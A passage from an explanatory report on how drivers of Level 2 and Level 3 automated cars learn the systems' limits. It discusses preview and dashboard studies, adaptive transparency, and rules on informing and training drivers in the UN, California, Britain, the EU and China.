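Another approach is to show drivers what the automation would do before they hand over control. *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (Shen, Wijayaratne and Driggs-Campbell, 2021) describes a framework for this called AutoPreview. The driver controls the car while a copy of the autopilot runs in the background. The copy cannot steer or brake, but the driver is told what it would do and what might happen as a result. Drivers could in principle use AutoPreview at a difficult junction to learn where the autopilot would request a takeover, change lanes or fail.

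The experiment tested a small part of this idea. Two groups of five people watched three-minute videos from a driving simulator. One group's videos had previews, and the other's showed the autopilot itself driving. Both groups then watched eight five-second scenes and predicted when the autopilot would change lanes. The preview group's average timing error, weighted by their confidence in each prediction, was 0.67, versus 1.09 for the other group (p < 0.05).

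The preview group was also less confident, at 0.55 compared with 0.78. If Shen and colleagues multiplied each error by the person's confidence, lower confidence would have reduced the preview group's error score even if its predictions were no better. Nobody in the experiment drove, decided whether to switch the autopilot on, or saw it request a takeover or fail. The experiment therefore suggests that previews help people predict a routine manoeuvre, but it does not show that they teach drivers the limits of the autopilot's operating domain.

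Previews could still help teach drivers the system's limits. If the driver is braking for a stationary lorry and the preview shows the autopilot continuing at 65 mph, the driver has seen a silent failure without being put in danger by it. But they would have to notice the mismatch while driving, and one safe preview on a clear day would give them little information about how the system would perform on the same road in fog.

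### Should the car refuse instead?

In the Twente simulator, a researcher triggered the tutor's feedback by hand. A tutor in a real car would need to detect fog to warn about it at the right moment, and a car that can detect fog could block the automation from being switched on. Blocking it also works for drivers who were never trained or have forgotten their training.

Drivers do use these systems where they should not. *Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and their Safety Consequences*, an earlier study, followed 50 people for a year in their own partially automated cars. It found 47 crashes, near-crashes or similar safety-critical events with the automation in use, and drivers were misusing it in 57% of them. Misuse included using the system away from highways, doing side tasks and taking hands off the wheel, so a location check would have prevented only some of it.

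Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, allows hands-free driving only on certain mapped highways, as CarPro's *NTSB cites driver inattention in BlueCruise fatal crashes* explains, but the driver must still judge whether conditions are safe. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a crash in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024. A Ford in hands-free mode was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks, where the limit had been lowered from 55 mph to 45. It hit two stationary cars and killed both drivers. The Ford's driver was impaired and had probably been using a phone. The road was mapped for hands-free driving, but the speed, the roadworks and the driver's condition all made it unsafe.

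In letters the following month, the NTSB (2026) recommended that Ford limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit with the system on. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that set maximum speeds based on what each system can handle.

Some conditions are much easier for a car to check than others:

| Condition | What a car could check | What is left for the driver |
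|---|---|---|
| Road type | Its position on a map | Whether roadworks have changed the road |
| Speed | Its own speed and the limit it has on record | Whether a temporary limit applies |
| Lane markings | Whether its cameras can see them now | Whether they disappear further on |
| Weather | Whether its sensors are working poorly | Whether fog or heavy rain lies ahead |
| Obstacles | Those its software recognises | All the others |
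| The driver | Where the driver is looking | Whether they are tired or have been drinking |

A driver needs to know and check every condition for using the system if the car enforces none of them. If the car enforces some, the driver needs to know which ones and watch for the rest. The list of conditions left to the driver is shorter but perhaps harder to learn, because it differs between cars and can change with a software update.

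A Chinese standard for automated driving goes further than a map check. According to *自动驾驶汽车的设计运行条件具体指什么？*, a post by the motoring blog 车圈寻访社 (2026), manufacturers must declare whether their system allows each of a long list of conditions, including the state of the driver and of the car itself. The system must block activation or end automated driving safely under any condition that is not allowed. If the car could recognise every condition reliably, drivers would have very few left to judge themselves.

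Merriman and colleagues want trained drivers to act as a backup when a car fails to detect unsuitable conditions. Their results suggest that this backup would be weak, since 10 of their 15 fully trained drivers switched the system on among potholes. Cars that block automation in conditions they detect as unsuitable could weaken it further, if drivers begin to treat the car's offer as proof that the road is suitable. None of these experiments tested this, because the car offered automation in all conditions.

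Refusing activation also cannot replace supervision at Level 2, because the road can change after the driver switches the system on.

The NTSB also wants new Level 2 cars to record when they deny activation. These records would show how often drivers try to switch the system on when the car does not allow it, and whether training reduces these attempts.

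## Can the car's own displays do the work of training?

The car's displays give drivers information during the drive, so a driver who has forgotten a lesson about roadworks may still notice a warning when approaching them. That information can also change along with the software. In simulator experiments, well-timed warnings have led drivers to take over sooner. Displays that show how the system works have mostly improved drivers' knowledge or raised their trust, with little effect on how they drive. A display cannot warn drivers of a failure that the system has not detected, so drivers still need some training.

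### Five kinds of information

Researchers call this information transparency. The term covers several kinds of information, and each could correct a different mistake:

| What the car shows | Mistake it could correct | When the driver receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Which mode is on | Thinking the car is steering when it is only controlling its speed | All the time, with a signal at each change |
| What the car has detected | Assuming the car has detected everything the driver can see | All the time |
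| What the car will do next | Expecting it to brake when it is about to change lanes | A few seconds before the manoeuvre |
| How certain the system is | Taking a smooth drive as proof that the system is coping well | As certainty falls |
| Whether the operational design domain (ODD) is about to end | Expecting the system to carry on through a sharp bend | Seconds before the limit, if the car can predict it |

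The mode is the easiest of these to show, but drivers may still misunderstand what a change of mode means. In *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, Kim (2024) asked drivers online what would happen after they intervened. Most understood that they would take back control of the speed by braking and of the steering by turning the wheel. They disagreed about whether the car would still control its speed after they turned the wheel. A driver who steers round a pothole and believes that this has switched off the whole system may be surprised when the car speeds up again. Separate icons for steering and speed could prevent this if the driver looks at them.

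### Showing what the car has detected

If a car marks every object it has detected, a driver can find out what it misses by looking for unmarked objects. Yang, Inoue and colleagues (2021), in *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results*, tested this with 18 drivers aged 20 to 25. Their simulated Level 2 car recognised cars, buses and lorries, but not motorcycles or traffic cones. One group had a head-up display, which drew a box around each recognised vehicle in the driver's view of the road, and the other group did not.

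Motorcycles and cones appeared several times in the neighbouring lane, where they were harmless. Each driver then faced one real hazard in each drive, a car pulling out from a side road in one and cones in the driver's own lane in the other. The group with the display intervened no sooner in either case (p = 0.56 and 0.64). Some were apparently looking at the display when the hazard appeared.

The display did seem to improve what drivers knew. After both drives, the two groups gave significantly different answers about whether the car could recognise motorcycles (p = 0.0004) and bicycles. Yang and colleagues conclude that the display helped drivers understand the system. But they compared the groups on 18 questions at three points and mention no correction for making 54 comparisons. Only the difference on motorcycles would remain significant after a strict correction.

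The groups did not differ significantly in whether they thought it acceptable to look away or use a phone while the system was on. A driver can learn from the display that the car misses motorcycles without concluding that someone has to watch for them.

### Warning that a limit is near

Other displays warn drivers before the system reaches a limit. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) compared two interfaces for a Level 2 car in a simulator. The basic interface showed only which functions were on. The multimodal interface used sight, sound and touch. A cloud on the instrument display grew and turned from yellow to red as a limit approached, and a message gave the cause and the action to take. When the system handed back control, the driver heard descending notes and felt the steering wheel vibrate.

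Forty drivers aged 39 to 65 attended three weekly sessions. In the first and last sessions, they drove for 30 minutes through 20 situations involving bends, slow traffic, fog or missing lane markings. The system handled 16 of these and suspended the steering in the other four, one of each kind. In the second session, the drivers practised each kind of situation separately.

The display helped with different things in different situations:

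| Situation | Time the information was visible | Knowledge that the limit exists | Driving after the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend | 20 seconds | Better | No significant difference |
| Slow traffic | 8 seconds | Better | No significant difference |
| Fog | 3 seconds | No significant difference | 13–14 cm closer to the centre of the lane |
| Missing lane markings | 3 seconds | No significant difference | No significant difference |

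So drivers learned about a limit when they had time to read about it but did not drive better in that situation, while in fog they drove better without knowing more. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that the growing cloud guided drivers through their peripheral vision, while the text and icons improved their knowledge only when drivers looked at them. This is plausible, but the sounds and vibrations could also explain the better steering in fog, because the basic version had neither.

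The evidence that drivers gained knowledge is also weaker than the table suggests. Drivers answered 12 questions about the system, and the two significant differences (p = 0.029 and 0.032) would not remain significant after correction for 12 comparisons. When asked whether the car could brake enough for any vehicle ahead, drivers with the better display scored only 3.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.0 for the basic group. All 40 drivers had worked through a tutorial that covered this limit.

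The multimodal display also had drawbacks. Drivers rated their workload at 21.6 out of 60 with it, compared with 16.2 with the basic display. Monsaingeon and colleagues point out that both scores are low, and that a little more work might keep a bored driver engaged. Drivers with the multimodal display also looked at the instruments more before bends and missing markings, which is useful if they look back at the road in time.

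Their trust rose more between the first session and the last, although the display was meant to show the system's limits. Perhaps the warnings reassured drivers that the car would always alert them when they had to step in. That was true in this simulator, where every suspension came with a warning, but the same belief would be dangerous on a road.

### A dashboard for the design domain

The largest effects on behaviour come from a dashboard designed to show when a Level 2 car is reaching the end of its ODD. In *Improving Drivers’ Behaviour When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, Ebadi (2020) first observed ten people driving with a display in which only a small blue light showed that the system was on. Only four took over before a hazard on a curve. Ebadi then asked drivers to help design a better display. Several said that a picture of a steering wheel did not look like a request to take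 over, and half suggested adding a pair of hands.

For the main experiment, 42 drivers used one of three dashboards:

| Dashboard | What it showed | Drivers who took over, across four situations | Average time before the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A blue light while the system was on | 19% | 1.5 seconds |
| Basic | A clearer status icon, and a takeover request 5 seconds before a hazard | 63% | 4.1 seconds |
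| Advanced | The same, plus a beep and an icon for the road ahead 8 seconds before a hazard | 81% | 6.4 seconds |

The icons announced a merge, a curve or a junction. Drivers with the advanced dashboard took over about two seconds earlier than those with the basic one, and Ebadi attributes this to the information about the road. But the icon also appeared three seconds before the takeover request, and on average these drivers took over before the request came. A plain beep when the icon appeared, at eight seconds, might have had much the same effect, but the experiment did not include one.

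Ebadi's summary also ranks the advanced dashboard above the basic one for situation awareness, which drivers rated themselves on a questionnaire. But the only statistically significant difference was between the advanced and original dashboards.

One of the four situations was a junction where no hazard appeared and no takeover request came. Ebadi thinks drivers should take over at junctions anyway, because many systems may not detect a pedestrian or a crossing car. Nobody with the original or basic dashboard took over, but 36% of drivers with the advanced dashboard, which displayed the junction icon, did. The other 64% left the system on, although they saw or could have seen that a junction was coming. They may not have known why a junction matters, which a lesson can teach.

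Drivers learn to dismiss alerts that rarely matter, and a warning at every junction would rarely matter because most junctions are uneventful. The Tesla drivers in the IIHS study similarly learned to silence the attention alerts. Drivers in Ebadi's experiment met only a few situations in one session, too few to show whether they would still respond after a month of junction icons.

### Announcing and explaining what the car will do

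A car can also announce its next manoeuvre through words, pictures or forces on the steering wheel. Kim tested spoken and visual announcements with 22 drivers, who supervised a Level 2 car on a simulated motorway while other vehicles merged in front of it. Each drove once without extra information and once with each of four displays. Two displays showed only the vehicles the car had detected, and the other two also announced what the car would do, for example that it was slowing down. In each pair, one display used pictures alone and the other added sound.

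Drivers trusted the car most when the display gave them all the information, in pictures and sound. They trusted it significantly less with either of the displays that left out the next manoeuvre. Their braking hardly changed with the display. Eight drivers braked at least once in each of the five conditions, and eight never braked. Drivers braked only when a vehicle cut in five metres ahead and the car braked hard. How closely the other vehicle cut in and how hard the car braked affected trust far more than the display did.

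Kim counts the higher trust as a benefit, and it may be one for a driver who would otherwise switch off a system that works. But at Level 2, how quickly drivers step in when the car does the wrong thing matters more than whether they feel at ease. The automation never failed in this experiment, so we can't tell whether drivers who had heard the car announce its manoeuvres correctly would be slower to step in.

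An explanation adds the reason for an action. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) studied what happens when some of the explanation is wrong. Thirty drivers used a simulated Level 3 car with a small humanoid robot that spoke to them. Everything the robot said was accurate for half the drivers, while one in three pieces of information it gave the other half was false. On the first drive, the robot always said what was happening and why. On the second, it said only what was happening, and drivers could ask for more.

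When the robot explained everything at once, drivers complied with takeover requests about equally often whether or not its information was accurate. When they had to ask for the explanation, those with the inaccurate robot complied less (p = 0.035). Taylor and colleagues conclude that full explanations may keep drivers from adjusting their trust to an unreliable system.

That worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Drivers ignored a takeover request only nine times in the whole experiment, out of 240. The full explanation always came first, so by the second drive the drivers had also had longer to notice the errors. And it is not clear that ignoring the request showed better judgement. A Level 3 driver is supposed to take over when asked, even if the reason given is wrong. (In this simulator the car avoided the collision anyway.)

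Inaccurate information had a clearer effect on takeover time. Drivers took 2.45 seconds to take over with the inaccurate robot and 1.54 seconds with the accurate one. Taylor and colleagues think the slower drivers were checking the road against what they had heard. If so, the delay was partly sensible, but in an emergency drivers would still lose nearly a second.

Eighteen of the 30 drivers preferred the full explanation, but some of the others found it distracting or too long. Nine never asked for more information when they could, so explanations given only on request may not reach the people who need them. Ebadi describes a more encouraging result from another 2018 study by Körber and colleagues, in which explaining takeover requests improved drivers' knowledge of the system without affecting their trust.

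Conversational assistants make it easier to produce explanations, but timing them is still a problem. *When2Talk*, a paper from September 2026, is about when a proactive in-car agent should talk. If a driver has only three seconds to act, a sentence that takes that long to hear is little use, so long explanations probably belong on quiet stretches of road or after the event.

### Adapting the amount of information

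If too little information leaves drivers ignorant and too much overloads them, a car might adjust the amount to the driver. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for doing this, though it was tested on a different task. People searched simulated buildings for gunmen with help from a robot, which surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. Its recommendations were right 70% of the time.

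The robot could present its findings at three levels of transparency. At the low level, it gave only its report and recommendation. The medium level added a bar showing how much danger its sensor had registered, and the high level also included seven thermal images from inside the building.

The method uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making decisions about something that cannot be observed directly. Here the hidden things are the person's trust and workload:

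| Part of the model | In the building search |
|---|---|
| States | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Observations | Whether the person follows the recommendation, and how long they take to decide |
| Actions | The robot's recommendation, whether its last one was right, and the level of transparency |
| Reward | Fewer seconds lost through wrong decisions and slow ones |

The program can choose only the transparency. The recommendation depends on the building, and the last result has already happened.

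After each decision, the program updates its estimate of the person's state. If *b*(*s*) is the probability it gave to state *s* before, *a* is the action and *o* is what it has just observed, the new probability of state *s*′ is

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *p*(*o* | *s*′) Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

where the sum runs over all the earlier states *s*. The sum predicts how the action will have changed the person's trust and workload. The first factor then corrects the prediction by how well each state explains what the person did.

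For example, the model starts with a probability of 0.871 that trust is high. People with high trust reject a recommendation about 2.13% of the time in this model, and people with low trust 99.7% of the time. If somebody rejects the first recommendation, and we ignore any change in trust beforehand, the probability of high trust becomes

(0.871 × 0.0213) / (0.871 × 0.0213 + 0.129 × 0.997) ≈ 0.13

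In this model, a single rejected recommendation is enough to change the estimate of a person from probably trusting to probably sceptical. "Trust" therefore means little more than following the last recommendation. Someone who studies the thermal images and correctly sees that the robot is wrong also counts as having low trust.

The reward has two parts. Searching a building takes 3 seconds in light armour and 7 seconds in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour costs another 20 seconds. The other part is the time the person spends deciding. The program combines them as

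*R* = *ζR*<sub>decision</sub> + (1 − *ζ*)*R*<sub>time</sub>

where both parts are negative, because they count seconds lost. A high *ζ* (zeta) gives more weight to correct decisions, and a low one to quick decisions. The program then picks the level of transparency with the best expected total over this building and later ones, averaged over the states the person might be in.

Given the penalties, more information can be worth the time it takes. Half the buildings contained gunmen, so when the robot recommended light armour there was still a 30% chance of meeting them. Following that advice carried an average penalty of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for ignoring it and wearing heavy armour. People who trusted the robot completely would therefore do worse than people who never listened to it. With a high *ζ*, the program showed the thermal images when trust was probably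 very high, to make people check.

Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people and tested three versions of the program, with different values of *ζ*, on another 197. Showing everything all the time led to the best but slowest decisions. The adaptive versions fell in between. With *ζ* at 0.91, people made better decisions than with a constant medium level of transparency, but took longer. The program therefore let the designers choose a compromise between accuracy and speed, but it did not beat constant transparency on both.

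This would be harder to do in a car. The people searching buildings accepted or rejected a recommendation every few seconds, which gave the program frequent observations. A Level 2 driver may do nothing for 20 minutes because she trusts the car, because she is daydreaming, or because nothing needs doing. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) mentions a model of trust and workload for Level 2 driving, and *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) applies another approach to Level 3.

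Displays that draw boxes around what the car has detected pose a further difficulty. A missing box can teach a driver that the car has not detected a motorcycle only if the display marks everything the car detects. If some boxes are hidden to reduce workload, a missing box could also mean that the car has detected the motorcycle but the display has hidden the box.

### Failures that no display can announce

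The dashboard uses the same data as the steering and brakes. It can therefore warn of fog that blocks a sensor or of a sharp bend on the map, but not of a silent failure, such as a lorry that the software does not detect.

Displaying the system's certainty does not solve the problem of silent failures. A measure of certainty shows how strongly the data support the software's conclusion, and it can be high even when that conclusion is wrong. Adding a second sensor helps because a disagreement between the two can trigger an alert, but an error that both sensors miss still produces no warning.

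Some of the warnings in Ebadi's experiment would be impossible on a real road. The hazards included pedestrians hidden behind a parked lorry and a block of buildings, but the takeover request came five seconds early because the simulator's designers knew where the pedestrians were. A real car could use a map to warn of the junction, but not of a person it had no way to detect. Ebadi cites such hidden hazards as a reason for developing a training programme as well as a dashboard.

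A display can still help when the car fails silently, but the driver has to detect the failure. The lorry is visible through the windscreen but missing from the screen, so a driver who compares the two can work out that the car will not brake. But this takes time, and the driver has to know that a missing object means danger. A driver who sees the lorry with several seconds to spare would do better to brake than to look down and check the display.

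Training therefore has to cover what the display leaves out. Drivers need to know which hazards the car tends to miss, and that the absence of a warning does not mean the road is safe. The Australian driver had learned from everyday use to assume the lane was empty whenever the blind-spot monitor was silent. A good display could make this mistake more common, because drivers are more likely to wait for a warning if earlier ones have usually been right.

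Drivers also need to learn the display itself. Yang and colleagues explained the boxes to their drivers before the test, and Monsaingeon and colleagues' tutorial covered the symbols and the correct response to each. Their results show what a display adds once someone has explained it, so an owner who skips the manual may get less from the display.

None of these researchers assigned drivers to a display, a lesson, both or neither. Ebadi came closest by comparing the dashboard results with those of the interactive training programme that she and Roberts tested. Three situations appeared in both experiments: a merge, a curve and a junction. In most cases, trained drivers took over about as often as drivers with the advanced dashboard and did so earlier, even though the trained drivers received no alerts.

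Ebadi did not test these differences statistically, because the experiments took place a year apart and differed in other ways. The trained drivers had also finished their lesson just before the drive. A year later they would have to remember it, while the dashboard would still give its warning eight seconds before the curve.

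## Who must train drivers, and what do the rules require?

Drivers need some training to use even a good display. In December 2026, the main rules required carmakers to inform drivers about partly automated cars, but rarely required anyone to train drivers and almost never required a check that a driver understood the particular system in the car.

Informing, training and testing drivers are three separate duties. A carmaker informs a driver about roadworks by mentioning them in the manual, whether or not she reads it. Training her requires someone to make sure she works through a lesson. Testing her requires someone to ask what she would do at the roadworks, and to withhold the system or a licence if she gets it wrong.

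### Level 2 under the UN rules

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect in September 2024, contains the most detailed international rules for Level 2. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts negotiations on vehicle standards. EU countries and many others use UNECE regulations to approve new models before sale, but the United States does not.

Under Regulation 171, carmakers must provide free information in addition to the manual, for example in a video or on a website. A non-technical reader must be able to understand it, and it has to cover:

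- the driver's responsibilities and the appropriate use of the system
- what the system can and cannot do
- the system's boundaries, which are roughly its operational design domain (ODD)
- how the car behaves when it reaches or exceeds those boundaries
- how to switch the system on and off and override it
- what the messages and signals mean

The car must also tell the driver during the trip when it detects that it has reached or is approaching a boundary. Carmakers must design its messages to encourage drivers to understand the system's capabilities and their own responsibilities.

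Approval authorities audit the carmaker's documents and oversee tests on tracks and public roads, and the carmaker must monitor the system once it is in use, but none of these checks shows what drivers have learned. In the regulation's introduction, UNECE acknowledges that neither the rules nor the authorities can guarantee that drivers will review or understand the materials. It suggests better driver education and more uniform controls across brands, but places no requirements on drivers.

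The car must check the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver looks away while the car is moving at more than 10 km/h, the car has five seconds to prompt them to look back, three more to make the prompt more insistent, and another five to tell them to take control. At 110 km/h, a driver could travel about 400 metres without looking at the road before the car has to give that last instruction. If the car starts to stop by itself more than once because the driver isn't responding, the system must stay off for the rest of the trip.

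Later amendments allow Level 2 cars to do more. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes an adopted proposal to let the system start manoeuvres by itself and skip requests to hold the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Norway's representative had reservations about a further draft, because such extensions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. This concern is relevant to training too, because a driver whose car changes lanes by itself while her hands are in her lap has little to remind her that she is still supervising it.

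UN Regulation 157 on Level 3 lane keeping mainly sets requirements for the car. The system may switch on only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available.

In June 2026, governments adopted another series of amendments to Regulation 171 and a new regulation on automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The new regulation requires clear guidance for users on how these systems work and what their limits are, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* by the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations. The FIA points out that showing a car can drive is different from ensuring that an ordinary driver can operate it safely. Neither the amendments nor the new regulation was in force by early December, because governments have at least six months to object after the UN notifies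 them.

### California's education plan

California imposes one of the clearest duties to educate drivers, but only for Levels 3 to 5. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a new version of its rules on 28 April 2026. Some provisions took effect immediately and others later, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

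The rules themselves are in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. A carmaker that wants to sell or lease such a car to the public must submit an education plan when it applies for a permit. The plan has to cover the ODD, and it must also include:

- an agreement that the buyer has to accept before using the automated driving for the first time
- the parts of the manual that explain how to switch the system on and off, what happens if a sensor is damaged, and what the user and the manufacturer are each responsible for
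- instructions for getting software updates
- an explanation of how people who later buy the car second-hand will receive education

The agreement states that the buyer is "fully aware of and understands any and all capabilities and restrictions" of the system. The rules do not require a quiz or a supervised drive, so a buyer can certify this by pressing a button.

The DMV reviews the plan before it grants a permit. It can later restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the carmaker breaks the rules or gives misleading information. This gives carmakers a strong reason to have a plan, but the rules don't require them to measure whether it works.

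The rules also require much more education for Level 3 drivers than for Level 2 drivers, who need it more. Carmakers must certify that a Level 3 car cannot drive itself outside its ODD, whereas a Level 2 driver may have to judge alone whether the car is within its ODD. Since 2023, section 24011.5 of California's Vehicle Code has required dealers and carmakers to give buyers of new Level 2 cars a separate notice that names the feature and describes its functions and limits. The same applies when a software update adds such a feature. Because Mercedes-Benz and BMW are dropping Level 3 from their flagship models, few private buyers will receive the fuller education.

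### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how an approved car drives itself. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who must take over when the car signals them to. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, so the full scheme was not yet in force in December 2026.

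The EU's 2025 driving-licence directive comes closer to testing what drivers understand, because it adds driver-assistance systems to what learners have to know. Member states have three years to write the directive into national law and another year to prepare for it, so many learners won't notice a change before 2029. People who already have a licence won't take the new test, and a general question about lane-keeping can't show whether someone knows the limits of the car they will buy five years later.

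In the United States, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators published guidelines in 2019 for testing drivers in cars with driver assistance systems, but states do not have to follow them.

China's industry ministry told carmakers in April 2025 to define the limits of combined driver assistance (the Chinese term for Level 2) and to fulfil their duty to inform users. That September it published a draft compulsory safety standard for these systems, with a proposed start date in 2027. China finalised a separate standard for Levels 3 and 4 in 2026.

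Some of these rules are specific enough to compare:

| Rules | Duty to inform | Duty to train | Test of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, Level 2 | Carmaker | None | None |
| California, Level 2 | Dealer or carmaker | None | None |
| California, Levels 3 to 5 | Carmaker | An education plan, but no compulsory lesson | None beyond the buyer's own statement |
| EU licence directive | Not its subject | Not its subject | Theory test for new drivers, once countries apply it |

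### Names and advertising

Regulators have been stricter about how carmakers may describe these systems. Under Regulation 171, a carmaker's materials must not mislead customers about the system's capabilities, limits or level of automation. UNECE adds in the regulation's introduction that carmakers should not use marketing terms that national authorities have judged misleading.

Under California's rules, a carmaker may advertise a car as autonomous only if the car meets the legal definition and the company holds the right permit. Using a term that would probably lead a reasonably prudent person to believe the car is autonomous counts as advertising it that way. Section 24011.5 contains a similar ban for Level 2 features.

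The DMV has enforced its policy on names against Tesla. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed Autopilot misleadingly, and gave the company time to correct the marketing before the agency would suspend its sales. Tesla then avoided the suspension, according to a headline in Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026).

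Britain's Act creates offences for marketing that could confuse drivers about whether a car can drive itself, and these would cover such marketing of Level 2 cars. In April 2025, China's ministry also warned carmakers against exaggerated advertising.

These rules address a real problem, since names and sales material can shape what drivers expect. They are also easier to enforce than a duty to educate, because checking an advertisement is easier than checking what a driver understands. But a modest name only avoids misleading drivers. Someone who buys a car with "lane assist" still has to learn that it may fail in roadworks. Rules on carmakers and dealers also don't stop owners from posting videos of themselves asleep at the wheel.

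### What carmakers and trainers do

Some carmakers go beyond printed information. When California approved Drive Pilot in 2023, the DMV announced that before using it, drivers would have to watch a video explaining what the system could do and how to switch it on and off. Tesla has asked drivers to agree, before they first use Autopilot, to keep their hands on the wheel and remain responsible for the car.

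Mercedes-Benz's video is a compulsory lesson, while Tesla's agreement is closer to a reminder that drivers are accountable. Neither requires drivers to show what they have understood. A compulsory quiz would, at least for the questions it contained, but the AAA Foundation experiments showed that a better test score may do little to change a driver's decisions.

Driving instructors and dealers who want to teach these systems can turn to published guidance. In 2019, Manser, Noble and colleagues (2019), in *Driver Training Research and Guidelines for Automated Vehicle Technology*, set out five things that drivers of Level 2 cars should learn:

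1. the purpose of the systems, including their risks and benefits
2. the levels of automation, and what the driver is responsible for at each
3. how to change between assisted and manual driving, including when the system malfunctions
4. where the sensors and cameras are
5. the limits of each system

They considered the second probably the most important, because drivers who confuse the levels may not know what their job is. Knowing where the sensors are is also useful, because a driver who knows where the camera is can wipe mud off it.

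The guidelines also drew on a simulator study in Texas and a test-track study in Virginia. Participants in the Virginia study received either the relevant part of the electronic owner's manual or an interactive multimedia lesson. Manser and colleagues conclude from the two studies that the type of training affected mental effort and where drivers looked more than it affected short-term driving performance. Even after training, younger participants on the test track glanced away from the road during side tasks for about half a second longer per glance with the systems on than with them off.

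Teaching the limits of every system can produce a long list like the one that put off the drivers in DeGuzman's study. Trainers may also need several formats, since Manser and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which younger drivers preferred online videos or game-like exercises and older drivers preferred a demonstration by an instructor.

The more recent *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach* (2025), from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, has a chapter of practical guidance on delivering this kind of education and training. The report cites much of the research published since 2019, including DeGuzman and Donmez's comparison of training videos, the CHAT routine and the Southampton work on deciding when to switch the system on. Trainers don't have to follow either set of guidelines.

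### Drivers whom a lesson at the dealership misses

Training at the point of sale reaches the person who buys the car new. Many other people may drive that car during its life.

Second-hand buyers are the most obvious group that training may miss. California requires carmakers to explain how they will educate these buyers, but only for Levels 3 to 5. Educating them is also hard, because a carmaker may not know when one private owner sells a car to another. Second-hand buyers can use the free online material that Regulation 171 requires, if they know to look for it. However, IIHS found that used-car buyers were more likely to be unaware that their car had the system, and people who are unaware of it are unlikely to search for its limits.

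Drivers of hire cars have even less time to learn. A customer may collect an unfamiliar car at an airport at night and be on a motorway ten minutes later. In California, the education plan is for "end users", whom California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* defines as the people who own or lease the car. For a car hired for the weekend, the end user would seem to be the hire company, which could accept the agreement for its whole fleet without any of its customers seeing it.

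The same definition leaves out a partner, adult child or friend who borrows the car. A shared car may have a well-trained owner and three other drivers who learned by watching her. They will have seen her take her hands off the wheel many times, but perhaps never switch the system off for roadworks.

Software updates can make a trained driver's knowledge out of date. California requires carmakers to tell owners about safety updates, and automated driving must stay off until the owner has installed the available ones. Larger changes, such as allowing the system on a new type of road or raising its maximum speed by more than 15 mph, need new approval from the DMV, and the carmaker must submit an education plan with the application. But buyers only have to accept the agreement before they first use the system, so its limits could change after they have agreed to them.

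UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to tell users how an over-the-air update will change the car's functions. But people are used to dismissing update notes on their phones and may do the same in their cars. A driver who does read a phrase such as "improved lane centring" still will not know what to do differently.

### Should the car check that its driver is prepared?

One way to reach all these people is to build the check into the car. Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026) propose this in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, as part of a method for designing cars that do not frighten or confuse the people in them.

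Their method adapts a form of safety analysis in which engineers look for failures of control as well as broken parts. They first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a loss of trust or a feeling of having no control. They then identify hazards that could lead to those losses, set a goal for each hazard, and assign duties to the car or the driver. One hazard is a driver who is unfamiliar with the automation, and it leads to three requirements:

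- The car must verify that the driver is familiar with its automated features, for example from training records.
- If the driver is not familiar with them, the car must be able to offer a quick tour.
- The car must be able to document that the driver has opened the descriptions of the features.

This would put the duty in the right place, because a car that checks whoever is in the driver's seat would reach people who buy it second-hand, hire it or borrow it. It could also check drivers again after an update.

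The requirements are fairly weak as written. The car has to offer a tour but does not have to keep the automation off until the driver finishes it. A record that someone opened a description does not show that they read or understood it, and it might help the carmaker's legal defense more than it helps the driver.

The proposal is also untested. Sirgabsou and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary Level 4 car that brakes abruptly for a pedestrian and a dog, without involving any drivers. A Level 4 car does not rely on the driver to prevent a crash, so familiarity mainly affects how the driver feels. The safety argument for the same requirement is stronger at Level 2, where a driver unfamiliar with the car is supposed to supervise it.

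For a check of this kind to work, the car would have to identify the driver. Cars can already store a profile for each driver, but a borrower can use the owner's. A cabin camera could recognise faces, with some loss of privacy. More simply, the car could ask at the start of a trip whether the driver has used the system before, and show a short lesson if not. Some drivers would lie to skip the two-minute lesson, but an honest hire customer would at least learn that the system exists and has limits.

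### Compulsory or voluntary?

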